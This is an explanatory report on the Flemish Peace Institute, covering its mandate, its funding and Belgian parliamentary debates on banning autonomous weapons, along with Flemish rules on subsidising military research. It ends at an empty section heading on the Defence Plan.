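# The Flemish Peace Institute on military AI and autonomous weapons

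## What the institute is and what Flanders can decide

The Flemish Peace Institute (Vlaams Vredesinstituut) is a publicly funded body that researches and advises on peace and the prevention of violence. It works for the parliament of Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north of Belgium, and has its offices in the parliament building in Brussels. Its subjects include gun crime, history lessons, the arms trade, the defence industry and technology with military uses.

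Belgium divides control of military technology, including artificial intelligence, between its federal and regional authorities. Flanders subsidises research and licenses arms exports, while the federal parliament decides which weapons are illegal. The institute's main client can therefore refuse a subsidy or an export licence for a weapon, but cannot outlaw it.

### Why a regional parliament has a peace institute

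Belgian politicians tried for thirty years to set up a peace research institute before Flanders managed it. Vanpée (2011), in *Het documentatiecentrum van het Vlaams Vredesinstituut*, traces the first formal proposal to 1973, when members of the Dutch-language cultural council wanted an interuniversity centre for the study of war. A 1982 federal bill failed after circulating for some years. Two parties, the green Agalev and the Flemish-nationalist Volksunie, raised the idea in federal coalition talks in the late 1980s and the 1990s, but each time the negotiators could not agree on the design or the leadership. Van Dienderen and Schüttringer (1997) tried again in the federal parliament with *Proposition de loi créant un « Institut belge pour la paix »*, arguing that peace needs the active support of peoples as well as governments. A last federal attempt, in 2001, found too little support.

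In 2002 the federal coalition quarrelled over a licence to sell machine guns to Nepal, which was in the middle of a civil war. In the aftermath, in August 2003, the regions took over the licensing of arms imports, exports and transit. The Flemish Parliament now had to oversee a politically dangerous trade, and four of its members proposed a peace institute on 8 September 2003. A parliamentary agenda from April 2004 lists their proposal for the same meeting as a government report on the previous six months' licences and a leaked list of such licences.

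Under the original proposal, the institute would have advised on every individual export licence, according to Vanpée. After hearings with academics and the peace movement, the parliament's subcommittee on the arms trade dropped that role and added the prevention of violence to the institute's name. The full parliament adopted the founding decree (a decree is a Flemish law) on 5 May 2004, by a large majority according to the Flemish Peace Institute's *About* page. Because of the subcommittee's change, the institute comments on licensing policy, usually afterwards, and has no say in whether a particular shipment leaves.

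The decree tasks the institute with research, advice, public information and documentation. Documentation is mostly a library, which held about 9,000 titles in 2008. Vanpée quotes a definition of peace questions "in the broadest possible sense", including arms control, the international arms trade and the peaceful handling of conflict. A study of autonomous weapons would fit within that mandate, even though Flanders has no power to ban them.

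### Who runs it and who pays

A board of 19 voting members, appointed by the Flemish Parliament for five years, governs the institute. The Flemish Peace Institute's *Board of Directors* page lists six members nominated by the political parties, four by the Social and Economic Council (a consultative body of employers and unions), three by the universities and three by the peace movement, plus three co-opted members. The director, Nils Duquet, has only an advisory vote. Party nominees therefore hold fewer than a third of the votes, but they are not the only members with a background in politics. Orry Van de Wauwer, who sits for the peace movement, is a former member of the Flemish Parliament.

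A separate Scientific Council judges the quality of the research. The Flemish Peace Institute's *Scientific board* page lists eight outside specialists, among them Mark Bromley, who directs work on dual-use and arms trade control at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The board's vice-chair and the institute's director complete the council. In its evaluation for 2025, printed in *Friction*, the institute's annual report for that year, the council called the research "relevant, innovative, varied and of excellent quality". Because the director sits on the council, that verdict should probably count for less than a wholly external review. The reviewers can be critical, though, and one admitted to initial doubts about whether peace research was a suitable angle on the financing of arms companies.

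The parliament funds the institute through a yearly allowance and approves its budget and accounts on the board's proposal. EY (2022), in a study for the Flemish Government, put the institute's 2021 budget at €1,858,000 and its staff at nine. It still had nine staff in 2025, five of them researchers. The institute has no legal personality of its own and falls under the parliament's.

That dependence has twice raised questions about the institute's survival. Vanpée cites a May 2011 newspaper report that it was at risk of abolition. In 2022 the Flemish Government had EY examine whether to merge it and three other bodies into a new human rights institute. EY found no legal obstacle, but pointed out that the peace institute has no human rights mandate and that including it would blur the new body's purpose. The peace institute feared for its visibility and its reputation abroad, and it remained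 separate. The decree protects it by requiring balanced nominations to its board, which keeps any one party from dictating its advice. A parliamentary majority could still cut its allowance or rewrite the decree.

### How an advisory note comes about

An advisory note (*advies*) is the institute's formal recommendation to parliament or government, and it can originate in several ways. According to a brochure that the Vlaams Vredesinstituut wrote for members of parliament, a member with a specific question can contact the director or join colleagues in asking for a briefing. A full study requires a decision by the parliamentary committee that handles the matter. The institute can also begin on its own initiative, as it did for *Advies Vlaanderen en vrede in het buitenlands beleid* (2023), a note on peace in Flemish foreign policy. It judged the moment useful because elections and Belgium's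 EU presidency were due in 2024, and it commissioned the underlying study from Ghent University.

Research comes next, and the board bases its advice on it. A research report carries its author's name, while the board writes the advisory notes, with party nominees, unions, employers and peace campaigners all voting. Strictly speaking, only these notes are positions of the institute, not research reports or researchers' remarks at conferences.

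The institute's work on Ukraine began when the Foreign Affairs Committee of the Flemish Parliament asked for an overview of Flemish support since 2022 and ideas for future cooperation. The researcher Merel Selleslach and colleagues spoke to more than 100 participants from Flanders and Ukraine. On 17 June 2025 the institute published the report with an advisory note, and Selleslach and Duquet presented both to the committee the same day. The note recommended making Flemish plans for Ukraine's reconstruction part of a new "Eastern Strategy" with its own budget. The government published such a strategy in February 2026, with Ukraine as its starting point. It is hard to tell how much the institute influenced this decision, because the 2024 coalition agreement had already promised an Eastern Strategy.

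The decree requires the institute to advise every year on the government's arms trade report, even without a request. The report covers licences that the government has already granted or refused. The Government of Flanders' *Annual Arms Trade Report 2025* summarises the twenty-second edition. The institute addresses its advice to both parliament and government, as in the Vlaams Vredesinstituut's *Advies Vlaamse wapenhandel 2023* (2024), and presents it in the Foreign Affairs Committee, where members can question the researchers and decide whether to take the matter further.

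The institute's advice is not binding. EY describes its powers as essentially advice, research and promotional activities; it cannot handle complaints or block decisions. For example, according to The Brussels Times' *Flanders' military investments to be overseen by ethical committee*, the government agreed on the Flemish Defence Plan in April 2025, and with it scrapped a rule that had limited public research support to technology with civilian as well as military uses. The Flemish minister-president had opened the institute's conference on defence investment in March, but the institute's advisory note, with five conditions for the plan, did not appear until November.

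Federal politicians, as well as Flemish ones, ask the institute for advice. In January 2025 it wrote two advisory notes at the request of the federal parliament's Defence Committee, one of them on cooperation between Belgium's governments in defence innovation. Belgium decides on weapons bans at the federal level, so the institute can give its views there if invited.

### Flemish powers and federal powers

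Suppose a Flemish company writes software that recognises vehicles in aerial images. City planners could use it to count traffic, and an army could use it to find targets. That makes it *dual-use*, a term for goods, software or knowledge with both civilian and military uses. The Flemish Peace Institute's *Themes* page explains controls on trade in dual-use products mainly by the danger of nuclear, chemical and biological products reaching the wrong hands, but the same reasoning applies to software.

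If the company wants a subsidy to develop its product, it can apply to the Flemish innovation agency, VLAIO. Since 1994 Flanders has had a rule, the IWT guideline, against using innovation subsidies for projects that lead to applications in weapon systems. Other funding comes from the federal government, which in 2025 announced more than €3 billion for military innovation projects between 2025 and 2033, and from the European Defence Fund (EDF), which pays for joint military research across the EU.

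To sell a military version abroad, the company needs an export licence from the Flemish Government. The Arms Trade Decree of 2012 governs military goods, and IPIS's *Draft Flemish Arms Trade Decree* (2026) reports that the government gave final approval to a replacement draft on 8 May 2026. Flemish control often ends early in a product's life. The Flemish Peace Institute calculated in its *Annual report 2009* (2019) that more than 70% of licensed arms exports by value in 2008 went to foreign industry, which built the Flemish parts into larger systems. Flanders did not know the final user when it granted those licences, and in effect left decisions about re-export to the government of the buyer's country.

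If another manufacturer connects the software to an armed drone, the result may be an *autonomous weapon system*, a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human intervention. Campaigners and many parliamentarians call such a weapon a "killer robot". The Israeli Harpy is an existing example. It is a munition that circles over an area, detects a radar's emissions and dives into the radar, without an operator choosing that particular target.

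Many proposals for a ban use the standard of *meaningful human control*, which requires a person to keep real control over the selection and attack of targets. An operator has such control if they see the target, have time to check what it is and can call off the strike. It is doubtful that an operator has it when they approve a machine's suggestions every few seconds with no means of checking them. Much of the dispute over a ban is about cases between these two.

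Belgium's federal authorities decide whether the country allows such a weapon. The federal government runs the armed forces and buys their equipment. The federal parliament writes the law on prohibited weapons, and several of its members have proposed bans on killer robots. Belgium's diplomats speak for the whole country at the United Nations. Flanders has some influence there because Belgium's governments coordinate their positions beforehand, and a treaty that touches regional powers also needs the Flemish Parliament's consent.

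The division of powers is less clear in practice. When the federal government joins a weapons programme with other countries, Flemish firms may supply parts for it, which makes it harder for Flanders to refuse them an export licence. The institute warned in its *Advies verslag wapenhandel 2021* (2022) that such developments could leave less room for a Flemish export policy, and called for urgent and lasting coordination with the federal level.

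### Where military technology stands on the agenda

In 2025 the institute produced 15 research reports, publications and analyses, issued 5 advisory notes, and gave 4 presentations in the Foreign Affairs Committee. The titles in its annual report break down by subject as follows.

| Subject | Publications | Advisory notes |
|---|---|---|
| Arms trade, defence industry and dual-use | 6 | 3 |
| Education and remembrance | 4 | 1 |
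| Firearm violence | 1 | 0 |
| Radicalisation | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation with Ukraine | 1 | 1 |
| General (annual report, summary of the SIPRI yearbook) | 2 | 0 |

Arms and defence are the largest subject on this count, with six publications. Most of these deal with licences, company turnover, bank policies or the human rights duties of arms firms. Only one, John Pearson's report on innovation and dual-use, is mainly about the development of new technology, and none of the 15 titles mentions artificial intelligence or autonomous weapons.

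Most of the institute's other work is on different subjects. Diederik Cops is the only one of its five researchers whose fields include export control; the others work on gun violence, radicalisation, foreign policy, and education and peace policy. The institute counted 75 contributions to outside events, of which only about a dozen concerned arms exports, defence spending or military technology. Far more were for teachers, youth workers and local officials, on conflict in the classroom or extremism online. The institute came closest to autonomous weapons on 24 November 2025, when Cops took part in a round table in Düsseldorf on the development of drones and what arms control treaties could do about them. The German armed forces' verification centre organised the event.

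## Autonomous weapons and the Belgian attempts to ban them

The Flemish Peace Institute does not appear to have published a report on autonomous weapons, or an advisory note for or against a ban. The closest chapters in its *Annual report 2025* (2026) cover the Flemish defence-related sector and due diligence, the checks an arms company makes on the human rights risks of its business. The institute's mixed board would have to vote on any formal position, so the institute would not necessarily favour a ban.

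Belgium's debate on autonomous weapons has taken place in the federal parliament, mostly in the Defence Committee of the Chamber of Representatives, the lower house. Members proposed bans in three successive parliamentary terms. The Chamber passed a non-binding resolution in 2018. The committee approved a bill in first reading in 2024, but voted down a very similar one less than a year later.

### The 2018 resolution and the dispute over research

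The debate began in December 2016, when two members of the green group Ecolo-Groen proposed a ban on researching, making, trading and using fully autonomous weapons (Hellings and De Vriendt, 2016, *Voorstel van resolutie betreffende een verbod op het onderzoek*). They used the definition of Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, which was likewise based on the absence of human intervention after activation. They accepted that no such weapon existed yet, but thought two machines came close. The X-47B, an American prototype drone, could land on an aircraft carrier by itself but carried no weapons. A South Korean border robot could identify people and shoot at them if an operator gave the order.

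Hellings and De Vriendt also noted that supporters of such weapons expected fewer deaths among soldiers and police officers, lower costs, faster analysis of information and no attacks on civilians out of fear or anger. The two members replied that a machine without fear also lacks compassion, which often stops people from killing needlessly. They doubted that it could follow the law of war, which requires an attacker to tell civilians from soldiers and to call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. They also feared that governments would use force more readily if they risked no troops, and that police might use the technology against peaceful demonstrators.

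Peter Buysrogge of the Flemish-nationalist N-VA welcomed the subject in May 2017 but wanted to hear from scientists and ethicists first. De Vriendt assured the committee that a ban would not harm civilian robotics. He noted that more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers supported one, and that the treaty against chemical weapons had set a precedent. The committee held its hearing on 6 December 2017.

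Members drew opposite conclusions from that hearing, according to the committee report, *Voorstel van resolutie om de inzet van “killer robots” en gewapende drones* (Vandenput and Thiery, 2018). Buysrogge thought it showed that the weak point of the green proposal was its ban on research and development. Stéphane Crusnière of the French-speaking socialist PS thought it confirmed that the proposal was realistic and well founded. The governing parties then introduced a shorter text. On 4 July 2018 the committee voted 9 to 2 to work from the new text and approved it 9 to 1, with 3 abstentions. The full Chamber adopted it on 19 July.

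In this resolution the Chamber asked the government to help find an international definition of killer robots, to work for a worldwide ban on their use, to keep them out of Belgian military operations and to support civilian robotics. Hellings objected that a Belgian company or university could still develop such a weapon and sell it to anyone except the Belgian army. The text also left out the police. Hendrik Bogaert, a Flemish Christian democrat, replied that the word "ban" also covered production and military research. Richard Miller, a French-speaking liberal, replied that the resolution would make it impossible to export killer robots from Belgium. Alain Top, a Flemish socialist, pointed out that the requests to the government mentioned neither production nor research.

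Top and Hellings seem to have had the stronger argument. Bogaert himself said that the governing parties had written a new text because the committee disagreed about research and development. If the new text also banned military research, it is hard to see what they gained by writing it. But a resolution only asks the government to act, so nobody had to settle the point. In any case, the regions decide on most export licences and many research subsidies.

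Miller and a colleague also made a proposal that went further on financing. *Voorstel van resolutie over een actieve bijdrage van België* proposed that Belgium ban the financing of production and the purchase of lethal autonomous weapons, and consequently their possession and use.

The European Parliament passed its own resolution on 12 September 2018. The resolution called for a common EU position and talks on a legal ban, according to *Vragen van het lid Belhaj (D66) aan de Minister van Defensie* (Belhaj and Bijleveld-Schouten, 2018), an exchange between a Dutch member of parliament and the Dutch defence minister. It did not bind governments either. Belgian supporters of a ban wanted a law, but the Defence Committee rejected a first bill before the legislative term ended in 2019.

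### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Kris Verduyckt of Vooruit, the Flemish socialist party, introduced a new bill after the 2019 election. It would have added killer robots to the weapons prohibited by the 2006 weapons act, alongside anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. *Verslag van de eerste lezing* (Ponthier, 2024) covers the committee's seven meetings on the bill between May 2021 and April 2024. At a hearing on 10 November 2021, the committee heard presentations from the Belgian Red Cross, the Dutch peace organisation PAX, the campaign group Article 36, the Belgian armed forces and the arms control researcher Maaike Verbruggen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel.

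The Red Cross wanted a broad definition, covering any weapon that fires when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile". The user does not choose the particular target or the exact time and place of the attack, and may not know them. Some existing weapons fit this description, including air defences in automatic mode and loitering munitions such as the Harpy. A software update would be enough to make some remotely operated weapons autonomous.

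With a definition this broad, a complete ban would cover weapons that many armies already rely on. The Red Cross therefore asked for specific bans on weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently predict and on autonomous weapons that target people. It wanted limits on other systems, which armies might be allowed to use only against objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, for a short time and within a small area, and with an operator able to switch them off. Elizabeth Minor of Article 36 explained that the longer a weapon searches and the more ground it covers, the less its operator controls what it will hit. She advised Belgium to add a specific ban on systems that target people, because the text before the committee dealt only with the absence of meaningful human control.

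Major Dirk Naessens, who negotiated for Belgium at the UN in Geneva, presented Belgium's narrower category of *fully* autonomous weapons, those designed to operate outside a responsible chain of human command. He said that no such weapon existed and that no army should want one, because it would be unpredictable and unreliable. He thought the law of war already prohibited such weapons. He also disliked the term "killer robots", which has no precise legal meaning, and warned against confusing autonomous weapons with remotely piloted drones.

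The effect of a ban depends largely on which of these definitions it uses. A ban on fully autonomous weapons as Naessens defines them would not take any weapons away from the Belgian army, but it would probably leave the Harpy legal, since a commander decides to launch it. A ban on everything in the Red Cross's definition would take away air defences. The far-right Vlaams Belang opposed the bill, arguing both that killer robots did not exist yet and that, on a broad definition, other countries were already using them in Syria, Libya and the Caucasus. Verduyckt did not think a weapon had to exist before parliament could prohibit it.

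Verbruggen thought a definition should come out of the debate, and asked what makes autonomy dangerous. Part of her answer was machine learning, in which a program works out its own rules from examples. A program trained on footage from Afghanistan and Iraq may fail in the Arctic, and its makers cannot fully explain how it reaches a conclusion, so soldiers have trouble knowing when to trust it. By Verbruggen's account, an American crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 because it distrusted a computer that had correctly identified the plane as civilian. Patriot air defence crews later shot down friendly aircraft because they trusted their computers too much.

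These accidents undermine one side's claim that a human operator guarantees a sound decision and the other side's hope that better software will be enough. They are probably most useful as evidence of how much an operator needs to know for human control to be meaningful.

The speakers also disagreed about who is responsible for a war crime. According to the Red Cross, a conviction usually requires intent, which a court would struggle to find in a programmer or commander who could not foresee what the weapon would do. Naessens insisted that the state and the commander always remain responsible. Guillaume Defossé, a Green member, replied that no commander can foresee an algorithm's behaviour without fully understanding it. In *The Regulation of War in Times of Artificial Intelligence*, Franssen, Berrendorf and Deprez (2026) have since examined the legal aspects of autonomous weapons in Belgium,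 including criminal and military liability.

### Attack, defence and the vote of April 2024

When the committee returned to the bill on 17 April 2024, Verduyckt had brought its definition closer to the Red Cross's and removed the word "lethal". To reassure the doubters, he said the bill applied only to offensive weapons with human targets, so Belgium could still buy automatic defences against missiles.

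Buysrogge did not believe anyone could draw this line reliably. He wanted Belgium to invest in automatic air defence, where he expected AI to outperform people, and feared the bill would hold such work back. The N-VA opposed the bill. Buysrogge still wanted Belgium to lead internationally, and he spoke well of a separate green proposal for a treaty.

Testimony at the hearing had largely supported Buysrogge on this point. Some supporters of the ban had rejected the distinction between defensive and offensive weapons that Verduyckt was using to defend the bill. Daan Kayser of PAX, who favoured a ban, had told members that an army can quickly convert a defensive system into an offensive one. Naessens also found the distinction hard to apply, and Minor thought it distracted from the question of human control. Defossé had added that defensive weapons can be dangerous too, for instance if an automatic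 system mistakes an airliner for a fighter jet.

Bogaert, who supported the bill, suggested asking instead whether a system targets objects or people. This distinction is closer to the Red Cross's approach and easier to apply to a system that intercepts missiles. It is still unclear for targets such as fighter jets, which are objects with people inside.

The committee approved the new definition by 9 votes to 4, and the other articles by similar margins. Darya Safai of the N-VA then requested a second reading. The bill had not become law when the legislature ended that spring.

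### The Aerts bill after Ukraine

Staf Aerts and eight other members of Ecolo-Groen introduced a similar bill in the new legislature. Aerts, Maouane and colleagues argued that Belgium had led the way on chemical weapons, cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines and should do so again. The committee requested written opinions from the Council of State, the chief of defence, the International Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and the French Institute of International Relations. The Council of State, which advises on draft laws, gave its opinion in Raad van State (2024), dated 13 November.

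Aerts used the opinions to amend the bill, again adopting a Red Cross definition. He could also quote the chief of defence as being, "in that sense", in favour of a ban on autonomous weapon systems. Military advice was therefore not entirely against him, although the chief of defence may have had the narrow Belgian category in mind.

But Ponthier (2025) reported in *Wetsvoorstel tot wijziging van de wet van 8 juni 2006* that the war in Ukraine had changed the debate. Theo Francken of the N-VA said that Ukraine needed such weapons to win and that Russia used them without restraint. He called a total ban on research and development unrealistic and noted that the Belgian manufacturer FN Herstal was working in this field. Vlaams Belang added that a Belgian ban would give hostile states a tactical advantage, and that a machine without stress or fear might hit its targets more accurately than soldiers.

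The parties in the middle moved away from a national ban but did not defend the weapons. Nawal Farih of the Christian-democratic cd&v opposed systems that find and kill people without human intervention, but did not expect a Belgian law to stop other countries from building them, and wanted Belgium to lead efforts for a worldwide ban instead. Alain Yzermans of Vooruit was positive about the bill, which was largely his own party's text, but said Belgium must be able to fight an enemy with equal weapons.

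Aerts asked whether members would reason the same way if Russia used chemical or biological weapons. Christophe Lacroix of the PS pointed out that small states had already led the way in banning weapons. He also cited a French defence ethics committee, which considered it unconstitutional in France to let AI decide on the use of weapons.

Mines and cluster munitions show that a national ban can precede an international one, but they are an imperfect precedent for autonomous weapons. An inspector can recognise a landmine, whereas autonomy may be a software function in a weapon that looks the same without it. A Belgian ban on autonomous weapons would therefore be harder to enforce and harder for other governments to copy.

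The argument from Ukraine is strong against a ban that includes research or air defence, but weaker against a ban on machines that choose human targets, because Belgium could give those up and still shoot down drones and missiles. Members who wanted to keep defensive systems could have tried to amend the bill to ban only machines that choose human targets.

On 26 March 2025 the committee rejected the bill by 12 votes to 4. Aerts repeatedly asked the governing parties to explain their vote but got no answer. The PS, the greens and the far-left PVDA-PTB held five of the committee's 17 seats, and the other parties held 12. Vooruit and cd&v must therefore both have voted against the bill, unless one of those five members did. A year earlier, members of both parties had spoken in favour of Verduyckt's bill, but the parties had since joined a government led by the N-VA. Francken had told the committee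 during the coalition talks that the subject was part of the negotiations, so coalition discipline may explain the result as well as the war in Ukraine does.

### Who does the work on autonomous weapons

The Flemish Peace Institute was not among the speakers in November 2021 or the five bodies that the committee consulted on the Aerts bill. The committee knew of the institute, which sent it advice on defence innovation in January 2025, while the bill was still pending. Perhaps members chose organisations that had already worked on autonomous weapons.

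Other European organisations specialise in the subject. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) of SIPRI compared autonomous weapons with decision support systems, which help people choose targets, and recommended policy responses in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*. The comparison matters for Belgium because its bills were about weapons that act without human intervention. Such a ban would probably not cover an officer who merely approves a computer's suggestions.

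PAX also does research, but uses it to campaign. It first wrote about autonomous weapons in 2011 and helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013. According to PAX's *Killer Robots* page, the coalition has more than 200 member organisations in over 60 countries, and PAX has been involved in the UN talks in Geneva since 2014. PAX wants fully autonomous weapons prohibited and other autonomous weapons regulated. It also appeals to governments' own interests. PAX's *Waarom een verdrag voor autonome wapens noodzakelijk is* (2023) argues that a treaty would be good for Dutch national security and cites the Belgian coalition agreement's aim of an international ban.

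The Flemish institute has concentrated on the arms trade, where its own parliament has more power. In its advice on exports in 2023, the Vlaams Vredesinstituut (2024) calculated that Flanders had issued individual export licences worth €164.3 million, well below 2022 but above the other preceding years. It also highlighted the consequences of the Russian invasion for arms control and the first use of EU budgets for defence investment. Such figures can help members judge how much Flanders exports, but to find out how much control a person keeps over a weapon that contains a Flemish part, the institute would also need to study the technology and its military use.

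## Public money for military research

Flanders has no power to ban weapons, but from 1994 to 2018 it refused to subsidise research that led directly to them. The Flemish government relaxed this rule in 2018, dropped the remaining exclusions in 2025 and now runs its own programme for military innovation. In 2018 the institute saw no conclusive reason to change the rule. It has since accepted that defence investment can serve peace under certain conditions.

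### The IWT guideline

In 1994 the government of Luc Van den Brande barred the IWT, then the Flemish innovation agency, from supporting projects that led directly to applications in weapons and weapon systems. The rule also covered grants to individual researchers. Companies could still do military research at their own expense.

Whether the IWT could subsidise a project depended on the expected result. It could fund a version of the vehicle-recognition software from the first section that counts traffic, but not the software's adaptation for a missile. According to the Vlaams Vredesinstituut's *Advies over de actualisering van de IWT-richtlijn* (2018), the guideline was originally meant mainly to cover this later step, when a company turns a civilian invention into a military product. In practice, vague terms such as "military affinity" made it apply much more widely. Basic research was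 exempt. Applicants to the Flemish research fund FWO had to declare possible military uses, and the ethics committee of their university or institute then decided.

The institute first advised on the guideline in February 2007, when most politicians still agreed that Flanders should not subsidise military research. Its board unanimously recommended applying the spirit of the guideline to all Flemish public support, and asked for systematic reporting.

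That political agreement did not last. Early in 2018 the technology industry federation Agoria called for a looser guideline. The EU was preparing the European Defence Fund, which would pay only part of the cost of developing equipment, and in Belgium the regions control most public research money. Agoria feared that Flemish companies would miss out on federal and European budgets, and asked for a "level playing field". Peace groups, trade unions and academics wanted the government to keep and strengthen the guideline.

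The president of the Flemish Parliament asked the institute for new advice, which it issued on 15 June 2018. The institute conceded part of Agoria's case, since none of the other European countries or regions it had studied had a comparable rule. It was more sceptical about the economic benefits. Citing a 2008 study that the economists Dunne and Braddon wrote for it, the institute argued that military investment brings a limited return for the economy as a whole, though individual companies may profit. Civilian research appeared to offer more innovation and a better return, and military projects would take money from the same budget. The EU's plans also seemed contradictory, because it wanted to merge defence companies into larger groups while giving small firms more access to the supply chain.

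This is a good argument against military subsidies as a way to create growth. It has little bearing on whether Europe needs the equipment, and the board acknowledged that a country with an army has to invest in it. The blurring of civilian and military technology made a strict exclusion harder to apply, but it also weakened the case for military subsidies, because armies could increasingly adapt civilian inventions. The board found no conclusive reason to depart from its 2007 advice and wanted a thorough public and parliamentary debate before any change.

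### The circular that replaced it

Innovation minister Philippe Muyters submitted a replacement circular on 10 July 2018, 25 days after the institute's advice. The new circular largely followed a recommendation from VARIO, the Flemish advisory council on innovation and entrepreneurship. VARIO's *Mapping Vlaams defensie innovatie-ecosysteem en gewijzigde beleidskaders* (2024) describes how the circular worked.

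| Type of project | Treatment from 2018 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Firearms, artillery, ammunition, bombs, missiles and certain chemical weapons | No subsidy |
| Other goods on the EU's military list | Subsidy possible if an ethics committee did not object |
| Dual-use, with a mainly military business case | Subsidy possible if an ethics committee did not object |
| Dual-use, with a mainly civilian business case | Subsidy possible without the committee |
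| Any project in a federal, European or international programme with its own ethics rules | Co-financing possible without the committee |

VLAIO, the successor to the IWT, first assessed each application. Where necessary, the application then went to the Ethical and Strategic Advisory Committee, whose negative advice was binding. A separate decision committee made the final decision on all other applications.

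The institute did not get the debate it wanted, but it may have influenced the new test. It had recommended that, if the government allowed military subsidies, each project should fit Flemish policy on security, European integration, foreign affairs, arms exports, the economy and innovation. The new committee had to consider these same subjects, plus ethics. The circular also used the EU military list to define military research, as the institute had advised. But VARIO had given its own advice two months before the institute did, so the institute may not have been the only influence.

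The circular was never much of an obstacle to military AI. As VARIO's *Opportuniteiten en noden voor een brede Vlaamse defensie-industrie en defensie-innovatie* (2024) points out, companies that develop AI for military use often fall outside the excluded categories. A company that probably could not have obtained a subsidy for a missile could still have applied for one to develop software that helps a drone recognise targets, provided that the committee did not object.

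Few companies sought these subsidies. Between 2020 and September 2024, VARIO counted about 20 projects under the circular, 14 of them dual-use with a mainly civilian purpose. The committee had judged only four or five projects since 2018 and rejected none. VARIO could not tell whether the procedure put companies off, or whether they did not know about the subsidies or had no such projects.

### The European Defence Fund and autonomous weapons

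The European Defence Fund has a budget of about €8 billion for 2021 to 2027. Each year the European Commission publishes calls for proposals on military subjects, and groups of companies and research institutes, normally from at least three countries, apply. Independent experts help the Commission score the proposals. The fund can pay the full cost of research but only part of the cost of development. For prototypes, it pays a basic rate of 20%, with bonuses for certain projects, and governments or companies cover the rest. In Belgium, according to VARIO, the defence ministry covers the rest for purely military projects, so Flanders only has to contribute to dual-use ones.

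The fund's 2021 founding regulation excludes the development of lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions" when carrying out strikes against humans. It makes an exception for early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes.

This exclusion resembles the distinction between people and objects that Hendrik Bogaert proposed in the Belgian Defence Committee. It probably would not cover the Harpy, because the Harpy's target is a radar. The word "possibility" also allows funding for a weapon that lets an operator intervene but does not require the operator to do so. The exclusion is only a funding condition, so a member state can still develop an excluded weapon with its own money.

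The wording of the EU's exclusion mattered for Flanders because the Muyters circular exempted EDF projects from review by the Flemish ethics committee, on the grounds that the EU had its own ethics rules. Flanders could therefore co-finance through the EDF even a missile project that it could not subsidise directly. In such a case, the EU's exclusion and the Commission's ethics screening of proposals were the main safeguards against Flemish money funding an autonomous weapon.

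In 2018, while the EU was still designing the fund, the Flemish Peace Institute found it unclear how transparent the fund would be and how parliaments would control it. The institute was also concerned that the defence industry helped write the calls and assess the proposals, and then carried out the projects. Since partners would sell the resulting systems outside Europe, the institute wanted Flanders to have a say in the consortia and to make clear agreements on exports beforehand. Its advice did not discuss autonomous weapons.

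### Who receives the money

The institute has surveyed the Flemish defence-related sector twice. *De defensiegerelateerde industrie in Vlaanderen* (Cops and Viaene, 2022) identified the companies involved, estimated how much of their business was military and concluded that the sector was about to change in nature and size. *Vlaamse defensiegerelateerde sector* (Cops and Vandevoorde, 2025) updated the turnover and staff numbers from company accounts and added data on federal and European research grants.

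Turnover rose between 2020 and 2024 at 19 of the 25 companies for which the survey gives both figures (for two of them the later figure is from 2023). At OIP Sensor Systems it rose from €29 million to €71.7 million. Not all of this growth is military, and 2020 was the first year of the pandemic, which hit aircraft suppliers hard. The survey's military turnover figures are estimates based on each company's military share in 2022, which may be too low for companies that have since won large army contracts.

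The figures for European grants are firmer, because the EU publishes what each partner receives.

| Region | EDF projects, 2021–2023 | Funding received |
|---|---|---|
| Flanders | 31 | €47.0 million |
| Wallonia | 22 | €28.1 million |
| Brussels | 29 | €22.4 million |

Flanders received almost half of the Belgian total of nearly €100 million. This was the largest amount of any Belgian region, but only about 1.5% of the fund's budget. Five recipients received more than half of the Flemish money: dotOcean, Space Applications Services, the Von Karman Institute, Exail Robotics and the infrared sensor maker Xenics. Ghent University and KU Leuven together received just €1.3 million.

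Universities were more prominent in DEFRA, the federal programme for defence research. Flemish partners took part in 19 of its 27 projects between 2021 and 2024. KU Leuven was in five and the research centre imec in four. Many of the other Flemish participants were small, young technology companies that the Flemish Peace Institute had not identified as part of the defence sector in 2022.

Cops and Vandevoorde concluded that worries about Flemish access to European consortia seemed unfounded, which also casts doubt on Agoria's 2018 argument. Flemish partners joined 31 EDF projects, yet VARIO found only one company that had received Flemish co-financing for a European defence project, under a predecessor of the EDF. A lack of Flemish subsidies did not shut companies out. But the government had already relaxed its guideline by then, so the figures cannot show how companies would have fared under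 the old one.

It is much harder to find out how much of this money went to AI or autonomy, because the survey sorts grants by region and recipient, not by technology, and lists no AI project. Its clearest example of an unmanned system comes from a navy contract under which ST Engineering iDirect will supply electronics for the underwater drones of the Belgian and Dutch minehunting programme.

### The case for investment

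In November 2024 VARIO called on the government to go further, arguing that the threat to Europe had grown, that federal, European and NATO budgets were rising and that Flanders had strengths in AI, cybersecurity and data processing. Flanders has no large arms manufacturer, so its companies depend on others to include them in projects. VARIO therefore asked the government to help companies find partners, improve their access to the defence ministry and abolish the Muyters circular, which companies saw as a policy "with the handbrake on".

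VARIO had little evidence that the circular had blocked good projects. It cited anecdotes and explained that companies were too discreet about their military plans for a full count. It mainly argued that abolishing the circular would send a signal, and added that export controls and international treaties would still apply. But an export licence comes after the research, and VARIO itself noted that nobody can determine the product or its destination at the research stage. Export controls are therefore a poor substitute for checking a project before subsidising it.

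Industry also wanted to expand. The Brussels Times' *Around 200 Belgian tech companies consider defence investments* reports on a survey by Agoria and the Belgian Security & Defence Industry, which received 414 responses. At least 195 technology companies outside the defence sector said they were considering entering it. This shows real interest but not a commitment to enter the sector, and respondents also mentioned significant obstacles.

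Industry often cited finance as an obstacle. VARIO quoted Agoria's complaint that Belgian banks automatically treated defence companies as failing their environmental, social and governance criteria, but noted that banks were relaxing their policies. In March 2025 the Flemish Peace Institute published a study by Diederik Cops of the published policies of 15 large European banks, supplemented by interviews. According to the institute, the banks considered risks such as corruption and unwanted end use, but appeared willing in principle to work with arms companies. The findings suggest that companies can address some of the banks' concerns by showing where their products end up. They do not refute Agoria's complaint, because a bank's policy does not show how many loans it refuses.

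### The Defence Plan and the institute's conditions

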